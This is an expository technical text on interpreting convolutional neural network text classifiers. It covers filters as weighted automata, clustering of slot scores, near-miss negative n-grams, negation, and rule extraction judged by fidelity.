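A much older device, the weighted finite-state automaton, also adds up a score word by word. A finite-state automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, following transitions that each accept certain symbols. Regular expressions, the search patterns built into most text editors, describe automata of this kind. A weighted automaton attaches a number to each transition and returns a score instead of a yes or no. In the talk *Towards Interpretable Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing*, Schwartz (2018) gives the example of an automaton that scores "such a great talk" at 2.7, the sum of the weights 0.7, 1.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

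That automaton accepts only one phrase. Listing alternatives such as *wonderful* and *lovely* on each transition soon becomes impractical. Schwartz, Thomson and Smith (2018), in *SoPa*, instead let every transition accept every word, with a score computed from the word's embedding. If that score is an inner product plus a bias, each transition is a slot. A chain of $\ell$ transitions gives the n-gram starting at position $i$, and then the whole text, the scores

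$$s_i = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \langle \mathbf{w}_{i+k-1}, \mathbf{f}^{(k)} \rangle + b_k \right), \qquad s_{\text{text}} = \max_i s_i$$

A convolutional filter followed by max-pooling can be described as a chain of states. The filter for "still working perfect" has four states. *Still* scores 1.58 for the move from the first state to the second, *working* scores 1.22 for the move to the third, and *perfect* scores 3.62 for the move to the fourth. The chain has no branches and no state can repeat, so it matches only spans of exactly three words.

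Each transition has its own bias, but only the sum of the biases affects the result. Adding 1 to $b_1$ and subtracting 1 from $b_2$ would leave every result unchanged but make the first word look more important. Comparing words within a slot is therefore safer than comparing one slot with another.

A weighted automaton can combine its weights in different ways. Peng, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Recurrences*, describe the general requirement as a semiring, a set of values with one operation for combining weights along a path and another for combining alternative paths. The ordinary version multiplies along a path and adds across paths. A max-pooled filter uses the max-plus version, which adds along a path and takes the maximum across paths, and any transition missing from the chain counts as minus infinity. The equivalence holds only for filters that are linear before pooling.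 A filter that passed the joined embeddings through its own small network would generally have no exact split into slots and no chain of this kind.

Viewing such classifiers as automata makes it possible to prove what they can't do. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) shows that a one-layer max-pooled CNN can't recognize strings of *a*s and *b*s with exactly one *b*, although an automaton needs only a few states to do so. If a string has two *b*s far apart, each surrounded by *a*s, it contains the same windows as a string with one *b* in a long run of *a*s, so every pooled value is the same. Likewise, if a review makes the same complaint in the same words twice, some distance apart, the second complaint doesn't change the pooled values.

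Merrill also shows that these networks can recognise every strictly local language, a set of strings defined by which short substrings they may contain. Experiments fit the negative result. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), simple CNNs generally did no better than guessing on test strings of lengths absent from training, even for tasks that a finite-state automaton can solve.

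Peng and colleagues extend the automaton view to several recurrent networks, but it has limits as a way of reading them. For one design, the number of states grows exponentially with the window size, so they consider the result more conceptual than practical. A later survey, *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021), reports a proof that the view does not cover an idealised LSTM, a common recurrent network with a more flexible memory.

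### Skipped and inserted words

The fixed length is a limitation because people vary their phrases. Schwartz's examples include "such a great, funny, interesting talk", which has extra words, and "such great shoes", which lacks the article. A four-word filter covers only part of the first phrase, and its last slot takes in an unrelated word after the second.

SoPa (short for "soft patterns") adds two kinds of transition to the chain. A self-loop reads a word and stays in the same state, so the pattern can match text with extra words inserted. An epsilon-transition moves to the next state without reading a word, so the pattern can match text with one of its usual words missing. The full model multiplies the scores along a path and keeps each one below 1, so every extra step lowers the result. Suppose a two-word pattern gives *not* and *good* 0.9 each, and its self-loop gives other words 0.8.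 "Not good" then scores 0.81, and "not a very good" scores 0.52. A CNN filter too short to span all four words can't detect *not* and *good* together in the longer phrase.

Schwartz, Thomson and Smith also explain how a transition can act as a wildcard. If its weights are close to zero, it gives nearly every word the same score, and if it also has a large positive bias, it matches anything. Slots in a CNN can do the same. When all words score about equally in a slot, the ranking of its top words is mostly noise, so it helps to check how widely the scores vary before reading the list.

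On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, SoPa's accuracy was 85.6% and the CNN baseline's was 82.2%. On Amazon electronics reviews, the accuracies were 90.5% and 90.2%. SoPa's advantage over the baselines was larger with only 100 training examples.

However, the flexible transitions explain little of SoPa's advantage. Schwartz and colleagues switched SoPa to the max-plus arithmetic of a CNN and then removed self-loops and epsilon-transitions. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.0% on the film reviews and fell from 90.0% to 89.5% on Amazon. The resulting model is mathematically a one-layer CNN with several filter lengths, yet it beat the CNN baseline by 2.8 points on the film reviews. Much of SoPa's lead there must therefore come from something other than the kind of pattern it can express, such as the number and lengths of its filters. At least for these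 tasks, fixed-length patterns seem to capture most of the useful information.

### Reading a soft pattern

To interpret a pattern, Schwartz and colleagues score every phrase in the training data and list the five that score highest. They note that this works equally well for CNNs, where it means listing the best natural n-grams. One pattern's list includes "mesmerizing portrait of a", "engrossing portrait of a" and "clear-eyed portrait of an". Another pattern matches lengths of time, such as "five minutes" and "first half-hour". The lists also show where a pattern uses the extra transitions. One pattern took an epsilon-transition at the same point in all five of its best phrases, so training had in effect shortened it by a word.

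For a single text, the SoPa paper sets each pattern's score to zero in turn, recomputes the output and treats the change as that pattern's contribution. It then shows the strongest patterns next to the phrases that matched them. SoPa needs this recomputation for every pattern because, unlike in a standard TextCNN, the scores pass through further non-linear layers.

*RNN Architecture Learning with Sparse Regularization* (2019) goes further by removing states during training until very few patterns are left. One resulting model classifies Amazon reviews with 88% accuracy using three patterns, which fit in a small table. The model passes negative scores to its classifier, so the table includes each pattern's lowest-scoring phrases, which would be pointless for a filter followed by max-pooling and ReLU. The first pattern gives its highest scores to phrases like "not worth the time" and its lowest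 to phrases like "extremely pleased". The second contrasts *miserable* and *returned* with *superb*.

The third pattern is much less coherent. Its best matches start with *bad* or *horrible*, skip several words, and continue with *ltd* or *hl4040cn* and then *buyer*, *expensive* or *lens*. Several of these later words also appear in its lowest-scoring phrases, after *favorite*, *really* or *best*. The paper concludes that the pattern is really a collection of single words. Self-loops may partly explain why such unrelated words appear together. They let a pattern combine words from distant parts of a review, so it has far more possible combinations in a real text than a three-word filter does, and a word like *ltd* has many more chances to be matched with a high-scoring one. Even a list taken from real text can therefore contain words as uninformative as *crt*.

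## Finding several patterns and rejected phrases in one filter

A list of a filter's highest-scoring phrases can mix several kinds of phrase. It also omits low-scoring phrases, even those that differ from a high-scoring phrase by a single word. Jacovi and colleagues use slot activation vectors to separate the kinds and to find the low-scoring phrases. They also use these two procedures to test their proposed reasons why natural n-grams leave some slots unfilled.

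### Clustering the phrases that pass

The first procedure uses the slot scores of each natural n-gram that reaches a filter's threshold as coordinates, so a three-word n-gram becomes a point in three-dimensional space. Phrases that get their scores from the same slots lie close together, whatever their words mean. Jacovi and colleagues group the points with mean shift, an algorithm that doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance.

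Carreira-Perpiñán (2015), in *A review of mean-shift algorithms for clustering*, describes clusters as the peaks of an estimated density, the places where data points crowd together. The simplest way to find a peak is to start at one of the points, average all the points within a distance $h$, move to that average, and repeat until the position stops changing:

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \frac{1}{|N_h(\mathbf{x})|} \sum_{\mathbf{x}_i \in N_h(\mathbf{x})} \mathbf{x}_i$$

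Here $N_h(\mathbf{x})$ is the set of points within $h$ of the current position. Starting points that end at the same peak form one cluster. The published code requires the scikit-learn library, which also removes peaks that nearly coincide.

For one filter in the Yelp network, this produced two clusters, containing 83% and 17% of the n-grams. The table shows high-scoring phrases from each cluster, along with the clusters' centroids (central points), which Jacovi and colleagues treat as the typical slot patterns.

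| N-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *centroid of cluster 1* | 0.75 | 1.97 | 2.79 | 5.51 |
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 |
| am so grateful | 2.59 | 3.27 | 4.07 | 9.93 |
| overall very worth | 3.84 | 1.86 | 4.22 | 9.92 |
| also well worth | 1.83 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 9.11 |
| - super compassionate | 0.51 | 3.17 | 5.01 | 8.69 |
| a well oiled | 0.75 | 3.06 | 4.84 | 8.65 |
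| *centroid of cluster 2* | 2.87 | 2.17 | 0.12 | 5.16 |
| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 |
| go wrong pairing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.65 | 9.74 |
| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | -0.40 | 7.69 |

Most phrases in the first cluster consist of a filler word or punctuation mark, then an intensifier, then a word of praise, and the last word contributes most. In the second cluster, the first two of the three words contribute nearly everything.

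In Yelp reviews, "go wrong" nearly always follows a negation, as in "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong", so it is good evidence of a happy customer even when the negation lies outside the filter's window. This filter, which counts towards the positive class, gives "go wrong when" a score of 7.69 whatever comes before it. The phrase would therefore score the same in "things began to go wrong when the food arrived" as in a recommendation. Someone who read only the phrases, and not the reviews around them, could easily misdescribe the filter, because "go wrong" looks negative on its own.

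The phrases in the table also score higher than most phrases in their clusters. They total between 7.69 and 10.01, while the centroids total 5.51 and 5.16. If every phrase in the second cluster began with "go wrong", its centroid would begin with 3.97 and 4.12, but it begins with 2.87 and 2.17. Many of the cluster's phrases must therefore begin with other words, and Jacovi and colleagues don't print them. Listing some phrases near each centroid as well as the top ones would describe the clusters more fairly.

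### Choosing the bandwidth

The number of clusters depends heavily on the distance $h$, called the bandwidth. If we run mean shift on only the nine phrases in the table and merge peaks that are closer together than the bandwidth, we get the same two clusters at a bandwidth of 2.5. At 2 we get three clusters, because "go wrong when" separates from the other two "go wrong" phrases. At 4 we get only one.

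Jacovi and colleagues don't report the bandwidth they used. By default, scikit-learn's *estimate_bandwidth* uses the 0.3 quantile of the distances between pairs of points, which is the distance that 30% of pairs fall below. A smaller quantile gives more clusters, according to the manual for a similar function in Scilab. The default is reasonable for a filter like this one, because with an 83% to 17% split, about 72% of pairs lie within a single cluster. But if a filter had four equally common patterns, only a quarter of pairs would lie within a pattern. The default bandwidth would then extend from one pattern into another, and mean shift might merge them.

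Other automatic rules exist, and *A comparison of bandwidth selectors for mean shift clustering* (2013) found most of the rules it tested useful for clustering. Checking whether the result depends on the exact bandwidth is still worthwhile, and the notes to the published code for text filters include a warning that clustering is "not an exact science". *Deconstructing a galaxy* (2018), a study that used mean shift to group stars and other point sources by colour, raised and lowered the estimated bandwidth in steps of 0.05 or 0.1 to see whether the number of clusters changed. The same check on a text filter takes little computation.

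### Why the filter must also accept mixtures

A filter that accepts two patterns can't reject every mixture of them. Take two three-word phrases, $a_1a_2a_3$ and $b_1b_2b_3$, and swap their last words. Each word keeps its slot, so it keeps its score, and the totals before and after the swap must be equal:

$$s(a_1a_2b_3) + s(b_1b_2a_3) = s(a_1a_2a_3) + s(b_1b_2b_3)$$

At least one of the mixtures scores at least as high as the average of the two original phrases. If both originals reach the threshold, that mixture does too. The same argument applies to swapping the first or second words.

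"Was super intriguing" and "go wrong bringing" total 10.01 and 9.90, which adds up to 19.91. There are six ways to mix them, and they form three pairs that each add up to 19.91 as well:

| Mixture | Score | Its counterpart | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| go wrong intriguing | 13.93 | was super bringing | 5.98 |
| go super intriguing | 12.97 | was wrong bringing | 6.94 |
| was wrong intriguing | 10.97 | go super bringing | 8.94 |

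"Go wrong intriguing" scores 3.97 + 4.12 + 5.84 = 13.93, far above the 10.01 of the best natural phrase in the table. Even the weakest mixture probably passes the filter's threshold, which Jacovi and colleagues don't give. A centroid is an average of n-grams that all reach the threshold, so its total must reach it too. Ignoring any bias, the threshold is therefore at most 5.16, and all six mixtures score higher.

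The filter works anyway because people rarely write such phrases. Training is unlikely to lower the score of "go wrong intriguing" if the phrase never occurs, just as it is unlikely to correct the high score of *crt*.

This protection fails when a mixture is ordinary English. "Was wrong", for instance, is common in complaints. *Was* in the first slot and *wrong* in the second score 5.13 together, so any third word that scores at least 0.03 brings the n-gram to 5.16 or higher. If a customer writes that the order "was wrong" and continues with such a word, this filter would push the prediction towards the positive class. Other filters may well outweigh it, but looking for plausible mixtures like this is an easy way to find errors that neither cluster would reveal by itself.

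### How common such filters are

Jacovi and colleagues write that a single filter "can, and often does" detect several families of phrases. But they show the clusters for only one filter and don't say how many others had more than one cluster. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), a report on the workshop where they presented the work, repeats the word "often" without adding evidence.

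*What Does a TextCNN Learn?* (Gong and Ji, 2018) comes closest to counting the filters that respond to several patterns. Gong and Ji trained a network with two convolutional layers of 192 filters each to sort questions by what they ask for, such as a person, a place or a number. For each filter, they found the three n-grams with the highest activation and checked whether these came from questions of the same class. The three came from mixed classes for 95 filters in the first layer, almost half, and for 51 in the second.

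These figures don't measure the number of patterns, though. The Yelp filter would count as having a single class, since both of its patterns indicate positive reviews. Conversely, a filter can respond to one pattern that occurs in several classes. Gong and Ji found such a filter in a second network, trained on film reviews. Its top phrases were "an invigorating electric", "is refreshing absence" and a similar third phrase, and they interpreted it as detecting a grammatical pattern.

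Their other measure is more relevant. They call a filter a bridge if its activations correlate above 0.4 with those of two other filters whose correlation with each other is below 0.1. One bridge's top four n-grams were "How many equal", "How many hostages", "How many soldiers" and "Who lives at". It correlated with one filter for questions about numbers and another for questions about people, and those two filters had a correlation of 0.001 with each other. This is good evidence that the bridge filter detects two patterns.

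Gong and Ji counted 42 bridges in the first layer and 1,642 in the second. These must be counts of connections, not filters, because 1,212 of the second-layer bridges come from a group of only 64 filters. One filter can have many connections, so at most 42 of the 192 first-layer filters (22%) are bridges. The share of filters with several patterns could be higher, because the definition misses any filter whose patterns don't also have filters of their own.

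Later papers describe each filter as more uniform. *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (2020) concludes from a network trained on electronics reviews that filters tend to detect one specific type of meaning, and that different filters often duplicate each other. *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2021) describes the most important filters in a network trained on Yelp reviews as extracting specific semantic features. Neither paper bases its conclusion on clustering each filter's phrases. The 2021 paper's own examples are less uniform than its description suggests. One filter picked "refill our drinks" from one negative review and "gumbo was cold" from another.

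A small sample of a filter's passing phrases can easily miss a minority pattern. If 17% of the phrases belong to a second pattern, a random sample of five will include none of them 39% of the time.

Network size probably matters too, because each filter in Jacovi and colleagues' small networks may need to detect more patterns than it would in a network with hundreds of filters. A proper count of the filters that detect several patterns would run the clustering on every filter in networks of several sizes and report how the result changes with the bandwidth.

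It would also need a control, because the threshold itself affects the shape of the data. A phrase with a low-scoring first word can pass only if its other words score high, so the passing phrases show a trade-off between slots even if the filter has no distinct patterns. This trade-off may only stretch the cloud of points, but a few unusually high-scoring words in each slot could split it into separate clusters. One could test for this by shuffling each slot's scores among the natural n-grams, keeping the combinations that pass the threshold, and clustering again. If the shuffled scores gave the same clusters, the clusters would be weak evidence of how words combine in reviews. Units that respond to several unrelated things are well known in other kinds of networks, so it would not be surprising if many text filters did the same. But very few published examples currently support the claim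 that they often do.

### Searching for near misses

The second procedure starts with the highest-scoring n-grams in each cluster and searches for n-grams that differ from them in only one or a few words but score below the filter's threshold. The number of positions at which two n-grams differ is their Hamming distance. Jacovi and colleagues call the low-scoring neighbours negative n-grams.

There are two ways in which changing a word can push a phrase below the threshold. The new word may simply lack the high score of the old one, which Jacovi and colleagues call Case 1, or it may have a strongly negative score that cancels the contribution of the other words, which they call Case 2. To tell the cases apart, they remove the negative slot scores from the total, up to as many as the number of changed words. If $v_s$ is the score in slot $s$, $B$ is the set of removed slots and $t$ is the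 threshold, the n-gram belongs to Case 2 when

$$\sum_s v_s < t \le \sum_{s \notin B} v_s$$

The table applies this to phrases from one filter in the Elec network, where *'m* is the second half of *I'm*.

| N-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total | Without the negative slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 'm really pleased | 2.59 | 1.86 | 5.05 | 9.50 | |
| 'm not pleased | 2.59 | -3.40 | 5.05 | 4.24 | 7.64 |
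| 'm really upset | 2.59 | 1.86 | -1.14 | 3.31 | 4.45 |
| 'm really not | 2.59 | 1.86 | -2.49 | 1.96 | 4.45 |
| is extremely limited | 2.30 | 3.24 | -2.80 | 2.74 | 5.54 |
| is not good | 2.30 | -3.40 | 2.80 | 1.70 | 5.10 |

Jacovi and colleagues don't state this filter's threshold, so we will assume it is 5. "'m not pleased" then belongs to Case 2, because *'m* and *pleased* alone score 7.64, which would pass, but *not* lowers the total to 4.24. "'m really upset" belongs to Case 1, because *'m* and *really* score only 4.45 together, so the phrase would fail even if *upset* scored zero.

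The assumed threshold makes no difference to these two phrases. The paper lists "not very satisfied", which scores 4.66, among the rejected n-grams, so the threshold must be above 4.66, and any value from there up to 7.64 gives the same result. Other phrases are more sensitive to the threshold. "Is not good" is a plain negation, yet it belongs to Case 2 with a threshold of 5 and to Case 1 with a threshold of 5.2. "'m really not" belongs to Case 1 despite the -2.49 for *not*, because it has no word like *pleased* for *not* to cancel.

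Splitting the drop in score into two parts can be more informative. Changing *really* to *not* lowers the total by 5.26, of which 1.86 comes from losing *really* and 3.40 from the penalty for *not*. Changing *pleased* to *upset* lowers it by 6.19, of which only 1.14 comes from the penalty for *upset*. The penalty is 65% of the first drop and 18% of the second. These percentages don't depend on a threshold, but they are based on a neutral word scoring zero. If a slot's average score is far from zero, it would be better to measure each score from that average.

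The near misses also show that the filter does more than detect negation; it apparently responds to confident praise. In the second slot, *only* scores -2.82 and *probably* scores -1.66, so "is only good" and "is probably good" score well below "is surprisingly good", which scores 9.42.

There is some evidence that slots learn to rule words out. *Not* has a strongly negative score in all three slots of this filter (-2.60, -3.40 and -2.49), which would be an odd coincidence if its scores were arbitrary. In the Yelp filter, no n-gram with *not* or *n't* in the first slot reaches the threshold. But these are selected filters, and the paper doesn't show how the scores for *not* compare with those of other words in the same slots. If hundreds of irrelevant words also scored below -3 in the second slot, a score of -3.40 would be weaker evidence. Ranking the whole vocabulary by slot score would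 show whether the scores for *not* are unusually low.

The published code doesn't include the search, so anyone who wants to run it has to write it. It is best to search only natural n-grams, because otherwise the results will fill up with words whose low scores are as arbitrary as the high score of *crt*.

### "Not" as a fixed penalty

A penalty for *not* is useful in front of *pleased*, but the filter applies the same penalty in front of every word:

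| | pleased | upset |
|---|---|---|
| 'm really ... | 9.50 | 3.31 |
| 'm not ... | 4.24 | -1.95 |

Replacing *really* with *not* lowers the score by 5.26 points in both columns. "'m not upset" therefore scores lower than "'m really upset", although it describes a more contented customer. More training can't correct this within a single filter, because the difference between the two rows is the score of *not* minus the score of *really*, whatever the third word is.

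According to the survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), negation tends to make positive words negative, though less intensely so, and to make negative words less negative without making them positive. So people don't use negation as a simple reversal, either. For example, if *not* changes a word's sentiment from $v$ to $0.25v - 1$, a word at 2 drops to -0.5 and a word at -2 rises to -1.5. A filter can't compute this formula because it can only subtract, and the formula also requires multiplication.

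The filter also cannot turn a rejected phrase into evidence for the other class. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, so *not* can at most remove this filter's reason to call the review positive. Evidence that the review is negative has to come from another filter.

### Negation with several filters

A network can avoid this limit by using different filters for different negated phrases. Suppose a two-word filter gives *not* 3 points in its first slot and *bad* 3 points in its second, gives other words zero, and has a bias of -4. "Not bad" then scores 2, while "not good" and "very bad" both score -1, which ReLU turns into zero. The filter responds only to "not bad", and the final layer can give it a positive weight.

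Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, found signs of such a division in a sentiment network with 256 filters. They measured each filter's conductance, which is the share of a prediction that passes through it as the input changes gradually from an empty text to the real one. For "this is not good", three filters had high conductance that traced back to "not good", and other filters did the same for "not bad". Across about 4,000 sentences, the "not bad" filters also responded to phrases such as "never boring", "never lethargic" and "not too pretentious". The "not good" filters were less consistent and also responded to weakening words and some unrelated sentences.

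They also found that almost every filter pushed only towards positive or only towards negative sentiment. In a standard TextCNN with two classes, the final layer's weights guarantee this. Their network has another layer of ten units after pooling, so a filter could have pushed in different directions in different texts, and the result therefore reflects training. It is consistent with the Yelp filter, which has two patterns but one class.

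Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude that the network understands negation. They show that it has filters that respond to negated phrases, but they don't report whether it classifies phrases like "not bad" correctly. Koupaee and Wang (2018), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP*, present weaker evidence from heat maps in which adding *not* to a sentence visibly reverses some values. But their filters are one word long, so the network can detect *not* without identifying which word it applies to. For example, it gives exactly the same output for "not good but bad" and "not bad but good".

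Sun, Li and Lu (2023), in *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, trained several small networks on phrases from film reviews and compared the scores of adjectives with and without *not* in front. In the CNN, *not* made positive adjectives less positive, as it should, but it also made negative adjectives more negative. The word *not* appeared 2,086 times in negative training examples and 813 times in positive ones, so the network had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of negative sentiment.

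Sun and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. They show that, in networks of unlimited width and under certain starting conditions, a window's score is mainly a sum of contributions from its words, each based on how often that word occurs with each class. This goes beyond the arithmetic of one filter by suggesting that training may not produce the specialised filters a network would need. However, the result may not apply to a TextCNN, which keeps only each filter's highest response, because their CNN adds up the responses of all windows. Max-pooling lets a filter for "not bad" ignore the rest of the text, which could make specialisation easier. The test works on any classifier, and with a list of adjectives it takes only a few minutes to check whether *not* moves the negative ones in the right direction.

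The more radical solution is to multiply the representations of neighbouring words. Sun and colleagues tried a model that does this, and it made negative adjectives less negative. It reached 81.3% accuracy against the CNN's 79.2% when the training data included labelled sub-phrases. Trained only on whole sentences, it did worse than the CNN, at 77.8% against 81.0%, and its training was unstable on two larger collections.

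Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2015), in *Molding CNNs for text*, had earlier built multiplication into the filter itself. For a three-word n-gram, their model multiplies slot scores where an ordinary filter would add them:

$$g_k = \langle \mathbf{w}_1, \mathbf{f}_k^{(1)} \rangle \cdot \langle \mathbf{w}_2, \mathbf{f}_k^{(2)} \rangle \cdot \langle \mathbf{w}_3, \mathbf{f}_k^{(3)} \rangle$$

The model computes many such products, each with its own slot weights, and every output is a weighted sum of them. The full model also adds terms for single words and pairs, so it can subtract as well as multiply. It can also skip over words, as in "not nearly as good".

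On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the model scored 50.6% with five levels of sentiment, and a version with ordinary linear filters scored 47.2%. With only positive and negative classes, the gap was smaller, at 87.0% against 86.2%. The two versions differ in both the multiplication and the word-skipping, so the comparison doesn't show how much either one contributed. The multiplication also makes the filter harder to read, because a word's contribution now depends on its neighbours and the score no longer splits into one number per word.

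## Describing a whole model through its filters

Jacovi and colleagues propose describing a trained network with a short summary of each filter. The summary serves the purpose that a picture of a filter serves in computer vision, and it brings together the results of the earlier steps:

- the filter's class identity
- its threshold, with the purity at that threshold and the coverage, which is the share of pooled values that reach it
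- its clusters, each with the highest-scoring n-grams
- for each of those n-grams, the total score, the slot scores and the lowest-scoring negative n-grams.

Jacovi and colleagues' published code writes most of this to a separate folder for each filter. For filters of two or three words, it also draws a scatter plot of the clusters.

### A sample summary

The paper doesn't print a complete summary of any filter. The Yelp filter that responds to both praise and "go wrong" comes closest.

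| Item | Published information |
|---|---|
| Class identity | positive |
| Threshold | missing (at most 5.16, ignoring any bias) |
| Purity | missing (presumably at least 0.75) |
| Coverage | missing |
| Cluster 1, 83% of passing n-grams | typical slot scores 0.75, 1.97, 2.79; "was super intriguing" (10.01), "am so grateful" (9.93) |
| Cluster 2, 17% of passing n-grams | typical slot scores 2.87, 2.17, 0.12; "go wrong bringing" (9.90), "go wrong pairing" (9.74) |
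| Negative n-grams | no scored examples; *not* or *n't* in the first slot keeps an n-gram below the threshold |

The most serious omission is coverage, the share of reviews that reach the threshold. The summary could list the same phrases whether that share was 2%, which would make this a specialised filter with no role in most decisions, or 60%, which would make it one of the network's main sources of evidence.

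Different information is missing for the Elec filter that penalises *not*. The paper lists the filter's negative n-grams with their scores, but not its clusters, and the threshold could be anywhere between 4.66 and 9.26.

The proposed summary also omits the size of each filter's weights in the final layer. Without them, someone who knows that a positive filter and a negative filter both responded to a review can't tell how the network will classify it.

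The summary also becomes too long when a model has many filters. Suppose each filter has two clusters, and the summary lists five n-grams per cluster and three negative n-grams for each of those five. That makes 40 phrases per filter. A summary of a ten-filter network would have 400 phrases, which is manageable, but a summary of the quality filter in *Minerva*, which has 1,152 convolutional filters, would have 46,080.

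### Rebuilding a classifier from its words

One way to test how much such descriptions capture is to classify texts with the descriptions alone, without the network. Jacovi and colleagues don't try this, but Jindřich Libovický does in *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules*, using a cruder description: only the highest-scoring words in each slot.

The networks classify film reviews from IMDB as positive or negative. Libovický used 17,000 reviews for training, 7,500 for validation and 25,000 for testing, with equal numbers of each class. The smallest network has 500 one-word filters. Each larger network adds 500 filters one word longer than the longest in the previous network, so the largest has 2,500 filters of one to five words.

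A one-word filter becomes a list of words, and a review matches if it contains any of them. For longer filters, Libovický tried two kinds of rule. An "and" rule accepts any run of words that has a listed word in every position. An "or" rule treats each position as a separate one-word filter, so a single listed word anywhere in the review is enough. A rule counts as positive or negative depending on the sign of its filter's weight in the final layer, and the review gets the class with more matches. The procedure ignores the size of the weights and of the filters' scores.

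In a second experiment, Libovický trained a new linear classifier on the same yes-or-no features. The table shows the accuracy of each version in percent.

| Longest filter | Network | "And" rules | "Or" rules | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 83.4 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 86.2 |
| 2 words | 85.9 | 82.4 | 81.5 | 86.2 |
| 3 words | 87.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 86.0 |
| 4 words | 87.7 | 81.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |
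| 5 words | 87.8 | 82.0 | 81.6 | 85.9 |

With one-word filters, the rules lose only 0.4 points, even though they simply count matches. With longer filters, the network improves by 4.4 points while the rules get slightly worse.

Libovický notes that "and" and "or" rules perform about equally well and infers that the one-word filters are the most important. But the "and" rules for longer filters probably almost never match. One three-word filter has *yawn*, *incoherent* and *ludicrous* at the top of its first slot, *disappointing*, *acquit* and *appalled* in its second, and *heather*, *boredom* and *pasolini* in its third. These words combine into 27 phrases, such as "yawn acquit pasolini", that are unlikely to appear in a review. If the longer rules never match, the one-word rules determine every classification, however much the network relies on its longer filters. The network's 4.4-point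 gain suggests that it does rely on them, although some of the gain may come from having five times as many filters.

### What kinds of words the filters prefer

Libovický also looked up the most common part of speech of each extracted word. Adjectives made up 46.1% of the words from the one-word network and 30.7% from the largest network. Adverbs fell from 15.8% to 10.7%, numbers, which may come from ratings such as "1 out of 10", from 6.9% to 4.0%, and the remaining words, mostly function words, from 4.4% to 2.6%. Nouns rose from 14.6% to 24.6%, verbs from 11.2% to 19.0%, and proper nouns from 1.1% to 8.5%.

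The paper takes the decline in function words as a sign that long filters are unlikely to capture complex phrases. This doesn't follow, because a list of a slot's highest-scoring words leaves out words that lower the score. For example, such a list would never show the Elec filter's penalty for *not*.

The rise in proper nouns could mean that long filters have more slots with arbitrary words at the top, as with *crt* in the Elec network. *Heather* and *pasolini* look like examples. However, about 60% of the words extracted from each network appear in Opinion Lexicon, a list of about 2,000 positive and 4,800 negative words. This is some evidence against the explanation, because that share should fall if longer filters had many more arbitrary words.

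For words in the lexicon, the sign of the filter's weight predicts the listed sentiment with over 99% precision. This is good evidence that class identity correctly describes what these words contribute. It also suggests a misprint in the paper's examples, where the filters for *pointless* and *perfect* both have small positive weights.

### The claim of full recovery

*Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules* concludes that its rules fully reconstruct the sentiment classifier. The rules alone don't do this, except perhaps with one-word filters, so the claim depends on the newly trained linear classifier. That classifier beats the network by 2.8 points when the longest filter has one word and by 0.3 points when it has two. For the three networks with longer filters, which are also the most accurate, it falls short by a modest 1.2, 1.6 and 1.9 points. With 25,000 test reviews, the standard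 error of such a difference is about 0.3 points, so the shortfalls are unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of reviews.

The 2.8-point lead is also a problem for the claim, because a faithful copy of a network shouldn't be much more accurate than the original. The new classifier is more accurate because training gives every feature a new weight, chosen to predict the correct label. Its accuracy therefore shows that the extracted words carry enough information to classify reviews well, but not that the network uses them the same way.

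Word features can do well even when no network selects them. In *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019) compared Kim's CNN with logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained on the most frequent n-grams. Logistic regression came within four points of the CNN's accuracy on four datasets covering news, medical abstracts and questions. On a fifth, 20 Newsgroups, it was more accurate than the CNN, at 83.2% against 82.1%.

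A useful control for Libovický's experiment would be to train the same linear classifier on an equal number of frequent words, or on words from the Opinion Lexicon. If the control also reached 86%, the original result would show very little about the network's filters.

### Measuring agreement with the network

A description of a network should be judged by how often it agrees with the network, which accuracy doesn't measure. The one-word network classifies 83.4% of reviews correctly, and its rules classify 83.0% correctly. The two could agree on as many as 99.6% of reviews if they make nearly all the same mistakes, or as few as 66.4% if their mistakes never coincide. Libovický doesn't report how often they agree.

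The usual name for this agreement is fidelity. If $c^i$ is the class that the network predicts for text $i$, and $\hat{c}^i$ is the class that the simplified model predicts, then over $N$ texts

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{|\{i : \hat{c}^i = c^i\}|}{N}$$

The correct labels don't appear in the formula. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which extracts rules from a classifier for graphs, also trains its simplified model on the original model's predictions. Any disagreement between the rules and the original model is then a fault in the rules, even when the rules give the correct label.

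### Decision trees that imitate the later layers

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, built simplified models of text CNNs and measured the fidelity of those models. The CNNs have 50 filters each of lengths two, three and four, followed by a hidden layer of 150 units. Because of the hidden layer, no filter belongs to a particular class, so Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni assigned each filter to the class whose score correlates most strongly with its pooled value.

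They kept the filters and replaced everything after pooling with decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a predicted class. Here, each test compares one filter's pooled value with a cut-off. The approach follows *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), which uses a tree to approximate the overall behaviour of any model.

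The first step is to run the network over the training texts and record each text's 150 pooled values and predicted class. A separate tree for each class then learns to tell texts that the network puts in that class from all the others. The learning algorithm, CART, repeatedly splits the texts into two groups. It chooses the filter and cut-off that give the lowest average Gini impurity, weighted by the size of the groups:

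$$G = 1 - \sum_k q_k^2$$

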